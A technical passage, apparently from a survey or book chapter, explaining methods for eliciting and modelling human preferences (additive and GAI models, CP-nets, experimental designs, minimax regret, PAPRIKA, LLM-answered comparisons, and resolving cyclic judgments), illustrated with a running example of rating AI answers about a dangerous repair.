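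*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) shows that such a model is valid if and only if the rater is indifferent between any two gambles in which every combination of levels within each group has the same probability. For example, one gamble might offer an even chance of "warning, full" or "no warning, brief", and another an even chance of "warning, brief" or "no warning, full". Each gives a 50% chance of a warning and a 50% chance of full instructions, so an additive model has to value them equally. But by the rater's numbers, the first is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and the second (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. A model that groups caution with detail can value them differently, because "warning, full" and "warning, brief" have different probabilities in the two gambles.

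When groups of attributes overlap, the values of a group no longer mean anything on their own. We could add 5 to every entry of v₁ that involves full instructions and subtract 5 from every such entry of v₂, and all the totals would stay the same. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example in which such a shift turns the entries 10 and 5 into 5 and 10. A researcher therefore can't ask how good "warning, full instructions" is in isolation and use the answer as its entry in v₁.

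Their solution is to hold the neighbouring attributes at a reference level. To learn how someone values caution and detail, the researcher fixes correctness at, say, partly right, because correctness shares a group with detail. The question can leave out tone, which shares a group with neither caution nor detail. A few questions about complete bundles then put the groups on a common scale. With 26 attributes, the method was fast enough for a live exchange with a user. The shorter questions also help because few people can compare two descriptions of 26 attributes each.

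Someone still has to decide which attributes interact. Allowing every pair to interact would raise the socket example from 8 numbers to 32, and allowing every group of three would raise it to 64. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method that searches for the simplest set of interactions that fits the judgments. In one of its examples, four items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the first three together incur a penalty of 10. Five numbers reproduce the whole ranking, whereas a model with every interaction of up to three items needs 14.

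Even a simple model may fit someone's judgments with different sets of values that lead to different predictions. Suppose someone prefers item 4 to item 3, item 3 to item 2, and item 2 to item 1. The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit these judgments, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Items 1 and 4 together are worth more than items 2 and 3 under the first set (6 to 5) but less under the second (6 to 7). Gilbert and colleagues make a prediction only if all the simplest models that fit the data agree, and otherwise leave the two combinations unranked.

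### Preferences "other things being equal"

People often find it hard to put numbers on their preferences but easy to state conditional preferences, such as wanting full instructions if the answer includes a warning. A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) uses such statements. For each attribute, the rater identifies its *parents*, the other attributes that affect her preference for its levels. She then ranks the attribute's levels for every combination of the parents' levels. Each statement applies *ceteris paribus*, meaning it compares only bundles that are the same in every other respect.

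With two levels each for caution and detail, the rater with the safety worry might say:

- A warning is better than no warning.
- If there is a warning, full instructions are better than a brief pointer.
- If there is no warning, a brief pointer is better than full instructions.

The second statement ranks "warning, full" above "warning, brief". The first ranks "warning, brief" above "no warning, brief", and the third ranks "no warning, brief" above "no warning, full". Together, the three statements order all four bundles, including the ranking that the additive model could not represent.

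Adding tone, with the statement that warm is better than cold, gives eight bundles and 28 pairs. The CP-net orders 22 of the pairs, so the result is a partial order. In each of the other six, one bundle has the better tone and the other has the better combination of caution and detail, as with "warning, brief, warm" and "warning, full, cold". The rater may still have a firm view on these pairs that the statements don't express, so a pair that a CP-net leaves unordered is not necessarily incomparable for them.

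Boutilier and colleagues prove that if no attribute depends on itself through a chain of parents, at least one complete ranking agrees with all the statements. They also show that one can find the best bundle by picking the best level of each attribute that has no parents, then working down the net and choosing each remaining attribute's best level given the levels already picked. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Comparing two arbitrary bundles is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* reports that it is NP-hard even in nets without cycles, so the worst cases probably become unmanageable as the number of attributes grows.

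Some special cases are easier, as *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) also notes.

Statements that each seem reasonable can contradict one another. Suppose the rater says that warnings make no difference, other things being equal, but keeps her two conditional statements about detail. Then "warning, full" is better than "warning, brief", which is as good as "no warning, brief", which is better than "no warning, full", which is as good as "warning, full". This implies that "warning, full" is better than itself. She probably meant only that caution and detail should match, but a net that makes caution a parent of detail can't express that.

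Numbers can be added to a CP-net later. *Generic Preferences over Subsets of Structured Objects* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2014) describes a president who wants a committee with at least two members who are Republican or conservative. If he gets them, he also wants experienced members, because their recommendations carry weight. If he doesn't, he prefers inexperienced members, because they are easier to influence. The four combinations get the values 10, 8, 5 and 2, though infinitely many other sets of numbers would fit his statements equally well. *UCP-Networks* (2013) combines the two approaches by attaching values for overlapping groups of attributes to a net of conditional preferences.

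### How strong interactions are in practice

*On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) holds that single attributes are preferentially independent in most decision problems, with the choice of wine to go with a main course as a well-known exception. Data from health valuation support a similar claim, but a study of course schedules suggests otherwise.

Stolk and colleagues (2010), in *Discrete Choice Modeling for the Quantification of Health States*, asked people to choose between health states from the three-level EQ-5D. Their design allowed for interactions between any two attributes. Adding interactions to the model raised its pseudo-R-squared, a measure of fit that is 0 for no explanatory power and 1 for perfect prediction, from 0.266 to 0.277. Under the most common definition of pseudo-R-squared, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to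 participants' actual choices rose from about 60.1% to 60.6%. The larger model had 12 parameters but kept only seven of the original ten part-worths, so the interactions had partly replaced the part-worths.

In a reanalysis of the first large British valuation study, a simple model explained 43% of the variation in individual valuations but 97% of the variation in the average values of 42 health states. This suggests that most of the unexplained variation in individual valuations was disagreement between people about the same state. The model had an extra term for states with at least one attribute at the worst level, so it was not purely additive. The term is a kind of interaction because it applies only once, however many attributes are at the worst level. In pilot studies for the five-level version, similar terms did not improve the fit.

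Health is a favourable case for additive models. Almost everyone prefers slight pain to severe pain whatever their other problems, so the reversal in the socket example is very unlikely. Interactions with other problems can change how much pain matters, but a sum of part-worths will still give a mostly correct ranking.

Classes in a course schedule are hard to value separately, because whether a Monday class is convenient depends on what else happens on Monday. *Assigning Course Schedules* (Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu, 2018) studied how the Technical University of Munich assigned students to tutorial groups. A computer science student could have more than 700,000 possible schedules in one term. Students entered the times they were available, the breaks they wanted and a weight for each day, and an algorithm used this information to rank the schedules.

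The researchers then asked whether a simpler method, used earlier at the Wharton business school, could have produced the same rankings. Students there scored each course from 1 to 100 and could add adjustments for pairs of courses. For four students in Munich, with lists of 4,120 to 12,370 schedules, no set of course scores and pair adjustments reproduced the ranking exactly.

Counting a student's days on campus shows why pairs aren't enough. Three tutorials on different days take three days, and putting two of them on the same day saves one. If all three share a day, there are three such pairs, so saving one day per pair would leave her with no days on campus, but she still has to come in once.

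This result is weaker evidence about people than it looks. The algorithm generated the rankings, and students could rearrange only the top 30 schedules. About two thirds of survey respondents said they could express their preferences well, but only 169 of 1,736 students responded. The total errors were tiny, between 0.004 and 0.005 on course scores from 0 to 1, but a score of zero for every course would pass the test as printed, because it makes all schedules equal. The researchers presumably required some minimum gap between neighbouring schedules. Without knowing that gap, it is hard to say how bad the fit was.

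The algorithm's score is also a sum of scores for each weekday, which are based on the time spent on campus and the breaks. The same ranking is therefore additive when the attributes are days but not when they are courses. Before giving up on an additive model, researchers can try defining the attributes differently. In the socket example, they could merge caution and detail into one attribute with levels such as "full instructions with a warning". The merged attribute has more levels, but a rater can value each of them separately from correctness and tone.

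### Real values or shortcuts

Weak interactions in health data have two possible explanations. People may really think that pain is about as bad for someone who can't walk as for someone who can. Or they may find it too hard to imagine five problems at once, so they judge each one separately and add up the results. An additive model would fit the data well in either case.

Averaging can hide interactions too. If half the participants think that pain matters more when a person can't walk and the other half think it matters less, a model of the whole group may show no interaction, even though there is one in every participant's preferences. Random error makes small interactions harder to detect, and Bichler and colleagues cite older research in which error grew with the number of attributes people had to consider. Many valuation studies are also poorly designed for detecting interactions, because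 researchers chose the health states assuming that an additive model would be adequate.

Strong interactions don't prove that participants thought carefully either. A participant who looks only for the worst problem in each description will produce a strong interaction, because a second severe problem won't change her answer. The extra term in the British model could reflect this kind of skimming, or a real belief that any severe problem ruins a life.

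The two explanations predict different results when the task gets easier. If people simplify because they are overloaded, interactions should grow when they have more time, fewer attributes to consider, or personal experience of the illness. If they really value the attributes separately, the interactions should stay small. Recording where participants look can also help show whether they consider each description as a whole.

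For AI answers, the health results are a poor guide to caution and detail, because more detail isn't always better in the way that less pain is. They are a better guide to correctness and tone, where most raters would agree on which direction is better. A reward model that adds up separate scores for each quality relies on the same assumption as any other additive model, that the value of one quality doesn't depend on the others. Its developers can easily check the riskiest part of this assumption by asking raters to choose between a full guide and a brief pointer, first with a warning on both and then without it. If many raters reverse their choice, caution and detail need to be valued together.

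## Choosing which combinations raters compare

If raters have time for only 200 of the 3,240 pairs in the socket example, choosing those pairs at random would waste many questions, because nearly everyone prefers a right answer with a warning to a wrong answer without one. A *fixed design* avoids some of this waste by listing well-chosen questions before the study begins. *Adaptive questioning* chooses each question based on the answers so far. Both approaches save the most questions when preferences fit an additive model, but they can also make it hard to notice when preferences don't fit.

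### What a small selection can hide

A *full factorial* design includes every bundle. In 1945 the statistician David Finney introduced *fractional factorial* designs, which include only a carefully chosen subset. Suppose a researcher wants to know how caution, detail and tone affect a rater's scores for correct answers. With two levels of each attribute, there are eight bundles, and she tests four of them.

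| Caution | Detail | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| warning | full instructions | warm | 10 |
| warning | brief pointer | cold | 6 |
| no warning | full instructions | cold | 1 |
| no warning | brief pointer | warm | 4 |

Each level appears twice, and each combination of two levels from different attributes appears once. A design with this balance is *orthogonal*, which lets the researcher measure the effect of tone by comparing two averages. The warm answers average 7 and the cold ones 3.5, so a warm tone seems to add 3.5 points.

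In fact, this rater doesn't care about tone. Like the rater in the previous section, she wants full instructions only if there is a warning, and the 3.5 points come entirely from that interaction. In this design, an answer is warm exactly when its caution and detail match ("warning" with "full", or "no warning" with "brief"). The data therefore can't show whether she likes warmth or that match, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*.

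The additive model fits all four scores perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal its errors. But it gives 4.5 to full instructions without a warning in a warm tone, when the true value is 1, and 0.5 to a brief pointer without a warning in a cold tone, when the true value is 4.

Larger selections of combinations can separate more effects, and statisticians grade designs on this by *resolution*. At resolution III, as in the table, what looks like the effect of one attribute may be an interaction between two others. Resolution IV removes that problem but still mixes up interactions with one another, and resolution V separates those too. In a textbook example, an engineer studied how temperature, pressure, chemical concentration and stirring affect the speed of a filter. Eight of the sixteen combinations lead to the same conclusions as all sixteen, but they can't separate the interaction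 of temperature and concentration from that of pressure and stirring. The engineer can attribute the effect to the first pair by assuming that pressure, which had almost no effect alone, doesn't interact with stirring either. That assumption is reasonable, but the eight runs can't confirm it.

The smallest orthogonal design for the socket example that includes all three levels of all four attributes has nine bundles. The additive model has nine numbers to estimate (eight part-worths and an overall average), so no data would remain to test it. One of the nine bundles would also have to combine a refusal with full instructions, because every pair of levels from different attributes appears once. That bundle is impossible, and leaving it out would make the design unbalanced.

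### How much a pair can teach

When raters compare bundles instead of scoring them, the information comes from the differences within each pair. *D-efficiency* is a common measure of this information. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate two part-worths, the value of a warm tone over a cold one and the value of full instructions over a brief pointer. She writes each pair as a vector *z* with two entries, one for the difference in tone and one for the difference in detail. The sum of *zz*ᵀ over all pairs is the *information matrix*. The larger its determinant, the smaller the range of part-worths that fit the data.

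| Four pairs | Vectors | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| All differ only in tone | (1, 0) four times | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| Two differ in tone, two in detail | (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All differ in both | (1, 1) twice, (1, −1) twice | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The first design provides no information about the value of detail. The third has an advantage over the others because every answer helps to estimate both values. However, the vector (1, 1) stands for "full, warm" against "brief, cold", and the answers add little information if nearly everyone prefers "full, warm". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information from a choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater picks the first bundle. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when 95% agree, so the lopsided question provides about a fifth as much information.

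To find useful pairs, researchers therefore need a rough guess at the part-worths before raters compare anything. A Bayesian efficient design averages over many plausible guesses so that it doesn't depend too heavily on one. Bad guesses make the final estimates less precise, but they don't bias them if the model is right. In practice, the pairs that a computer selects as most informative often differ on many attributes at once, and people find those pairs the hardest to judge.

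### The EQ-5D-5L protocol

The EuroQol Group's standard protocol for valuing health states, which needs about 1,000 participants, applies these ideas. Researchers divide the questions into *blocks* and give each participant one block at random, so nobody judges more than a tiny part of the design.

The time trade-off part uses 86 of the 3,125 states, arranged in ten blocks of ten. Every block contains the worst state, 55555, and one of the five mildest, such as 21111, so that all participants see the full range of severity. The other 80 states each appear in only one block, eight to a block. If 100 people complete each block, each of these 80 states receives 100 valuations, each of the five mildest receives 200, and the worst receives 1,000. The target of 100 people per block came from a pilot study with 121 valuations per state, where the standard errors were about 0.01 for mild states and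 0.056 for severe ones.

The designers chose the 80 states by simulation. They simulated 1,000 people's values for all 3,125 states, drew 80 states at random, fitted an additive model to the values of those 80, and checked how closely it recovered the part-worths used in the simulation. After 10,000 attempts, they kept the selection that combined small errors with a good balance of levels. Because the simulated people had additive preferences, the search could not identify which selections were better for revealing interactions.

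Each participant also chooses between the two states in each of seven pairs, which come from a list of 196 pairs in 28 blocks. With 1,000 participants, each pair gets about 36 answers. A Bayesian search based on part-worths from a study of the older three-level questionnaire produced 186 of the pairs. The search scored 10,000 random sets of pairs, each under 1,000 guesses at the part-worths.

The designers picked the other ten pairs by hand so that some would compare two mild states, and those ten may bias the results. Suppose almost everyone finds slight anxiety a little easier to bear than slight pain. Their choices would be nearly unanimous, so the Bradley-Terry formula would estimate a large difference in value between two states that are nearly equal.

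Blocks also limit what researchers can learn about individuals. Seven choices are far too few to estimate one person's 20 part-worths, so researchers mostly learn about the population as a whole. A developer who wants to know whether raters fall into groups with different views about refusals would need more answers from each one.

### A test against all 3,125 states

Researchers can rarely check predictions for combinations that nobody judged. One team was able to because it had Chinese university students rate all 3,125 EQ-5D-5L states on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 ratings per state. The team then fitted a model to the data from only a few states and compared the model's predictions with the average ratings of all 3,125.

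| Design | States | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard protocol | 86 | 3.44 |
| Orthogonal | 25 | 3.40 |
| Orthogonal, plus the five mildest states and the worst | 31 | 3.87 |

The orthogonal design did as well as the standard one with less than a third of the states. With this kind of model, 25 well-balanced states seem to be enough to predict average ratings, and the remaining error seems to have other causes. Some of it may come from interactions that the model leaves out, and some must be noise in the averages. If individual ratings of a state had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 100 ratings would have a standard error of 2.

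The test is much weaker evidence about individuals, because averages over 100 students can hide interactions that differ from person to person. University students are also younger, healthier and probably more alike than the general public. And the students rated one state at a time, so they didn't have to weigh one problem against another as they would in a comparison or a time trade-off.

A second study, again with Chinese students, used time trade-off and found the larger design more accurate. On a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, the typical error was 0.053 with the 86-state design and 0.066 with the 31-state design. This test covered only 136 states, but it used the method that produces official values. The EuroQol Group kept the 86-state design as its default and considers the smaller one acceptable for countries with limited resources. Peru was the first to use the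 smaller design, and some of the resulting part-worths were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Researchers in India planned a study with 150 states, partly because judging more states makes it more likely that each unjudged state closely resembles a judged one.

None of this shows that 25 bundles would be enough for AI answers, where attributes such as caution and detail may interact more strongly.

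### Asking the question that matters most

Fixed designs spread questions over all the bundles, including those that would never be chosen. If the aim is to find one good option, adaptive questioning can skip most of these. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to pick questions that reduce *regret*, the value lost by recommending one option when another would have been better.

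Let U be the set of all utility functions that fit the rater's answers so far. The *maximum regret* of an option x is

MR(x) = the maximum of u(y) − u(x), over all utility functions u in U and all available options y.

The maximum regret of recommending x is the most utility a rater could lose by getting x instead of her best option, given her answers so far. The *minimax regret* choice is the option whose maximum regret is lowest.

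In the socket example, suppose each answer has a helpfulness score x₁ and a safety score x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the rater values the answer at w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂. The system has no information about w, her weight on helpfulness, except that it lies between 0.2 and 0.7. The system can give a guide without a warning, a refusal, or a guide with a warning.

| Option (x₁, x₂) | Value | Worst case | Maximum regret |
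|---|---|---|---|
| Guide without warning (1, 0) | w | w = 0.2, where the refusal is worth 0.8 and this 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Refusal (0, 1) | 1 − w | w = 0.7, where the guide without warning is worth 0.7 and this 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Guide with warning (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | w = 0.2, where the refusal is worth 0.8 and this 0.6 | 0.2 |

The guide with a warning is the safest recommendation, although it may not be her favourite. Suppose the system asks her to compare the guide without a warning to the refusal, and she prefers the guide. Then w must be at least 0.5, and the maximum regret of the guide with a warning falls to 0.1, at w = 0.7. The guide without a warning now ties with it, because its maximum regret is also 0.1, at w = 0.5. If she had preferred the refusal, w would be at most 0.5, and the refusal would have the lowest maximum regret, again 0.1.

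Boutilier and colleagues propose a better first question, which compares the current recommendation with the option against which its regret could be largest. Here, she would compare the guide with a warning to the refusal. If she prefers the refusal, w is at most 0.4, so the refusal is best for every remaining weight and the system can stop. If she prefers the guide with a warning, its maximum regret falls to 0.1, and one more question, comparing it to the guide without a warning, settles the choice without determining w exactly.

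Boutilier and colleagues tested a related strategy on a car-rental problem with 62 billion possible configurations and 150 unknown values. Each question was whether one of these values exceeded a certain amount. At the start, the best recommendation could fall short by 18% of the optimal value. The possible shortfall was under 2% after 80 questions and almost zero after 160. A strategy that halved the largest remaining uncertainty did much worse, because it asked about combinations that no available car had.

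These users were simulated and never made a mistake. The researchers described the comparison questions from the socket example but didn't test them. A real rater with a weight of 0.3 might accidentally choose the guide with a warning over the refusal. The system would infer that w is at least 0.4, ask its second question, and recommend the guide with a warning as certainly the best option, even though it is worth 0.6 to her and the refusal 0.7. No later answer would reveal the error, since the system doesn't ask questions whose answers seem to follow from earlier ones. A record without contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a rater is consistent if an adaptive system chose the questions.

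### Two attributes at a time

Minimax regret is a good guide for finding one option, but a health value set or a reward model has to rank every option. PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives") does this with simple questions. Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler introduced it in 2008 in *A new method for scoring additive multi-attribute value models using pairwise rankings of alternatives*.

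In PAPRIKA, raters choose between two options that differ on two attributes, and are told to assume that everything else is the same. For example, a rater might choose between a right answer in a cold tone and a partly right one in a warm tone. PAPRIKA skips questions in which one option is better on both attributes, because their answers follow from the order of the levels. In the socket example this leaves 54 questions, nine for each of the six pairs of attributes.

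The rater doesn't have to answer all 54. After each answer, the software works out which other questions it settles and removes them. Suppose a rater has the part-worths from the previous section, and her first four answers show that

- adding a warning is worth exactly as much to her as going from a brief pointer to full instructions,
- adding a warning is worth more than going from a cold tone to a warm one,
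- going from wrong to partly right is worth more than adding a warning, and
- going from partly right to right is worth more than adding a warning.

These four answers settle 38 of the 54 questions. For instance, they imply that any improvement in correctness is worth more to her than any improvement in tone, although she was never asked to compare the two. The software keeps presenting questions until all 54 are settled, then uses linear programming to find part-worths that fit all the answers.

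The questions are easy because they leave out most of the attributes, but this only works if preferences are additive. A rater who likes full instructions only when there is a warning can't say how much correctness she would give up for more detail until she knows whether there is a warning. If the question doesn't mention one, she has to assume either that there is a warning or that there isn't, and the software will apply her answer to both cases. A careless answer also does more damage than in a fixed design, because it affects every comparison the software infers from it.

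### Choosing questions for AI raters

AI developers have a much larger pool of possible questions, such as thousands of user requests with several candidate answers each. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, extends D-efficiency to this case. A program turns each request and answer into a list of numbers, or *features*. The method then gives each request a probability of being shown to raters, who rank its answers.

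The optimal design chooses requests with the probabilities that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that these probabilities also minimise the model's greatest uncertainty about any single request. Suppose that only one of 2,000 requests reveals how much raters value a certain feature. If requests are chosen uniformly at random, raters will see that request about once in 2,000 questions, while the optimal design shows it far more often. At least one optimal design needs no more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different requests, where *d* is the number of features. With 36 features, that is at most 666 requests, however many there are in total.

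In a test with 2,000 requests from a dataset published by Anthropic, 300 rankings gave as accurate an order as 1,000 from the best competing methods, including random selection. With 2,000 requests and five answers each from another dataset, called Nectar, 150 rankings did as well as 500. But the raters in both tests were simulated. The researchers fitted a model to the rankings already in each dataset and used it to generate new ones, so the simulated raters behaved exactly as the method assumes. They also didn't use the results to train a reward model for a language model. The method could reduce the number of rankings needed by much less with people whose preferences the features don't fully capture.

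Researchers have also tried selecting pairs using real people's answers. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues study how to put a whole list in order. Their method looks for pairs where the model is uncertain and raters are likely to disagree. Raters tend to disagree about close pairs, which a ranking is most likely to get wrong, so it is worth asking about these pairs repeatedly. Some earlier methods avoid them because a single answer about a close pair is unreliable.

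Bergström and colleagues tested their method by replaying people's judgments about which of two photographs looked clearer, which of two people looked older, and which of two political advertisements was more negative. It matched or beat the alternatives in every case, though the choice of method made only a modest difference for the clarity of photographs. They also tried adding a separate correction for each item to a model based on features. The feature model alone improved quickly and then stopped, but it kept improving with the corrections because they could account for what the features missed. In the socket example, this would mean starting with part-worths and then adjusting individual bundles to fit the data, although a bundle that nobody has judged would get no correction.

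A replay is a weaker test than a live study. The method could only select pairs that someone had already judged, and all the methods used the same limited pool, so they selected many of the same pairs.

### Faster questions about options too numerous to list

Sometimes a computer has to construct the options, such as delivery routes that balance time, fuel and other goals. Earlier methods solved two hard optimisation problems before each question, which could keep users waiting. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) instead generate 10,000 options in advance and select pairs from these. Their program keeps 25 estimates of how much each goal matters to the user, and favours options whose scores are high on average or vary widely between estimates.

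The new method cut the time to choose a question from 52.2 seconds to 0.004 for routes with 20 stops, and from 0.54 seconds to 0.004 for configuring a computer. It needed far fewer questions in only one of the two main tests. To get within 10% of the best possible result on average, it needed 20 questions instead of 66 for routes with ten stops, but 50 instead of 51 for computers. After 100 questions, though, the computers it chose fell 2.2% short of the best, compared with 6.6% for the older method.

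The two options in each question need to be dissimilar, so the program sorts the pool into groups of similar options and takes the two from different groups. When Defresne and colleagues removed this step in the routing test, 98.3% of the pairs consisted of similar routes, and the final shortfall rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

These experiments used only simulated users, whose preferences were weighted sums of the same attributes that the program used. A real person might give up long before the hundredth question. The pool can also contain options that break the rules of the problem, such as a computer that can't be assembled. Simulated users can compare these as easily as any others, but people may not know how to judge them.

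*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, by Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, is a later version tested with real users. It aims to learn which explanations of a Sudoku step people find easiest to follow. The researchers noticed that the second option in a pair was often no better than the first on any attribute, so the answer was obvious. Their program therefore requires the second option to be better on at least one attribute, and it favours questions about attributes that seem important or that it has rarely tested. It produced better explanations than the standard method with both simulated users and people. Sudoku explanations are a small and harmless domain, though, and people's preferences about them may be easier to learn than their views on when an AI should refuse a request.

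### Ranking several bundles at once

Another way to get more information from each question is to have raters rank more than two bundles. Ranking four bundles implies six pairwise comparisons, and ranking six implies fifteen. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, tested this in surveys about political candidates who differed in age, party, career and other attributes. In a conjoint experiment, researchers combine attribute levels at random and estimate how much each level raises or lowers a candidate's chance of being preferred, averaged over the other attributes.

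In the first experiment, with 2,211 participants, one group chose between two candidates six times and the other ranked three candidates four times. Both groups saw twelve candidates, but the standard errors were 12% smaller in the group that ranked, and 13% smaller in a parallel task about government budgets. A second experiment with 2,837 participants compared sets of two, four and six candidates over four rounds. Relative to pairs, the standard errors were 42% smaller with four candidates and 55% smaller with six. A researcher using pairs would need about three times as many participants to match the precision of sets of four, and five times as many to match sets of six.

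Part of that gain comes from showing people more candidates. When Robinson and colleagues compared one ranking of six candidates with three choices between two candidates, the estimates from the ranking still had 30% smaller standard errors. Rankings take longer, but they gave 32% to 42% more precision per minute.

The drawback is that people rank less reliably than they choose. After the main task, the researchers showed participants two of the candidates again. Those who had seen pairs contradicted their earlier choice 13% of the time, compared with about 22% for those who had ranked four or six. In another check, the researchers added a new candidate to two old ones. The order of the old ones changed for 19% of the people who had seen pairs and 25% of those who had ranked six. Excluding everyone who failed either check barely changed the estimates. Robinson and colleagues recommend sets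 of four for most purposes.

Their conclusion is convincing for averages over a population, where many individual errors cancel out, but less so for one rater's ranking, since roughly one in five of the comparisons would change if the rater were asked again. Ranking can also hide cyclic preferences and incomparability. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the six comparisons that a researcher extracts from it will always be consistent, even if the same person would have given cyclic answers to six separate questions. And a rater who finds two bundles incomparable still has to put one above the other, unless the form allows her to leave them unordered. The participants came from a commercial online panel whose members take many surveys, so the general public may find ranking harder.

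### Letting a language model answer

The most radical way to reduce the number of comparisons a person makes is to ask her for one written description of her preferences and have a language model answer the comparison questions for her. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with university courses. A student might write that she wants a free day each week, prefers morning laboratories, and doesn't want two courses that cover the same material. The language model uses this description to answer about 300 questions of the form "schedule A or schedule B?". A second model learns from those answers and from the student's own scores for individual courses, then picks her schedule.

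The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to the students, on average, than schedules based on the course scores alone, and 74% of students did better. In the same simulation, asking students 20 comparison questions directly gave a gain of 14.2%. The best rule for selecting questions gave the 19.3% gain, while every other rule, including random selection, gave about 10% to 11%.

The language model's answers matched the student's true preferences in about 72% of comparisons when its prompt included instructions to list the courses in each schedule and go through the student's wishes step by step. Without these instructions, its accuracy was about 60%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. To see how much accuracy mattered, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the model's answers with simulated ones that had random errors.

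| Accuracy of the answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

The simulated answers at 70% accuracy produced a larger gain than the language model at 72%. The difference barely exceeds the margin of error, but it would make sense if a language model's mistakes are more harmful than random ones. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over 300 questions, but a language model that misinterprets what a student wrote about laboratories will make the same mistake every time, and the second model will learn it as a preference.

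No real students took part. Another language model wrote the descriptions from lists of numbers that defined each student's preferences, and it may have described those preferences more completely than a person would. The simulated students also didn't compete for places, so each could have any five courses. On the other hand, most of the experiments used a small model from 2024, which current models far surpass. A stronger model exceeded 80% accuracy in a pilot test.

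Better models will misread people's descriptions less often, but they still can't recover preferences that people leave out. If someone describes how she wants an AI to handle dangerous repairs and never mentions tone, the model's answers about tone will reflect its predictions of what people like. It will also choose between the accurate guide and the refusal when she could not, unless the developers include an option for questions the description doesn't settle. A sensible check is to have each person answer a few dozen of the questions herself, including some about attributes her description doesn't mention, and compare her answers with the model's.

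## Finding a consistent subset of comparisons

Raters contradict themselves because they make mistakes, change their minds or have to choose between bundles they can't compare. Anyone who wants to build a ranking from a consistent subset of their comparisons has to decide which ones to discard. A computer can always find a subset without cycles, but there are usually several, and they can rank different bundles first.

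### Three degrees of consistency

The weakest requirement for consistency is that the comparisons contain no cycle. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) expresses this numerically by defining preferences as consistent if some utility function agrees with all of them. If the rater has also said which improvements matter more to her, the differences between the function's values must match those judgments too.

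A stronger demand is that the ranking respects *dominance*. One bundle dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, and it should then not rank lower. Suppose a rater makes two judgments about answers that all include a warning:

- "right, brief pointer, cold" is better than "partly right, full instructions, warm", and
- "partly right, full instructions, neutral" is better than "right, brief pointer, neutral".

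The two judgments share no bundle, so they can't form a cycle on their own. But if warmer is always better, the loser of each judgment dominates the winner of the other, so the two judgments and the two dominance relations together form a cycle.

The strongest of the three requirements is that an additive model fits, and it can be too strict. For example, the rater from an earlier section cares more about detail than tone in right answers, but more about tone in partly right ones. Her judgments contain no cycle and respect dominance, yet no part-worths fit them. A researcher who insists on an additive fit would have to discard a sensible judgment.

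Gilbert and colleagues test the fit with a linear program. The winner of each comparison must score at least 1 point more than the loser, minus an allowance, and the program minimizes the total allowance. If the total is zero, the model fits. If three judgments form a cycle, the scores cancel when their constraints are added, so the allowances must total at least 3. The program can reach this minimum by giving all three bundles the same score, or by satisfying two judgments and giving the third the whole allowance. A positive total therefore means that the judgments conflict, but it can't be used to identify which one is responsible.

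### One cycle, three rankings

Suppose a rater compares four answers, each with a warning and a brief pointer.

| Bundle | Correctness | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| a | wrong | warm |
| b | partly right | neutral |
| c | right | cold |
| d | wrong | cold |

She prefers a to b, b to c, c to a, a to d, and c to d. The first three judgments form a cycle. This could happen if she overlooks a one-step difference in correctness and goes by tone, but notices a two-step difference.

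Dropping any one judgment from the cycle leaves a consistent set of four.

| Dropped judgment | Ranking implied by the other four | Top bundle |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | b, c, a, d | b |
| b over c | c, a, then b and d in either order | c |
| c over a | a, b, c, d | a |

There are three consistent subsets here, all the same size. Each allows a ranking that respects dominance and fits an additive model, so adding those requirements doesn't narrow the choice. Someone who knows what the letters stand for would keep "c over a", because it is the only judgment in the cycle for which the rater noticed correctness. A program given only the letters might drop that judgment and rank the wrong answer first.

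The number of options multiplies with the number of cycles. Ten unconnected cycles of three judgments leave 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally large consistent subsets.

### Dropping as little as possible

A natural rule is to discard as few judgments as possible. We can represent each judgment as an arrow from the better bundle to the worse one. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. A *minimum feedback arc set* is the smallest such set or, if the arrows are weighted, the one with the lowest total weight. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, base each arrow's weight on how strongly the judges collectively favour one option over the other.

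Weights can break the tie in the example. Suppose the rater judges each pair in the cycle ten times, and prefers a to b nine times, b to c six times, and c to a eight times. The margins are 8, 2 and 6, so dropping "b over c" removes the least weight. The ranking is then c, a, b, which correctly puts c first.

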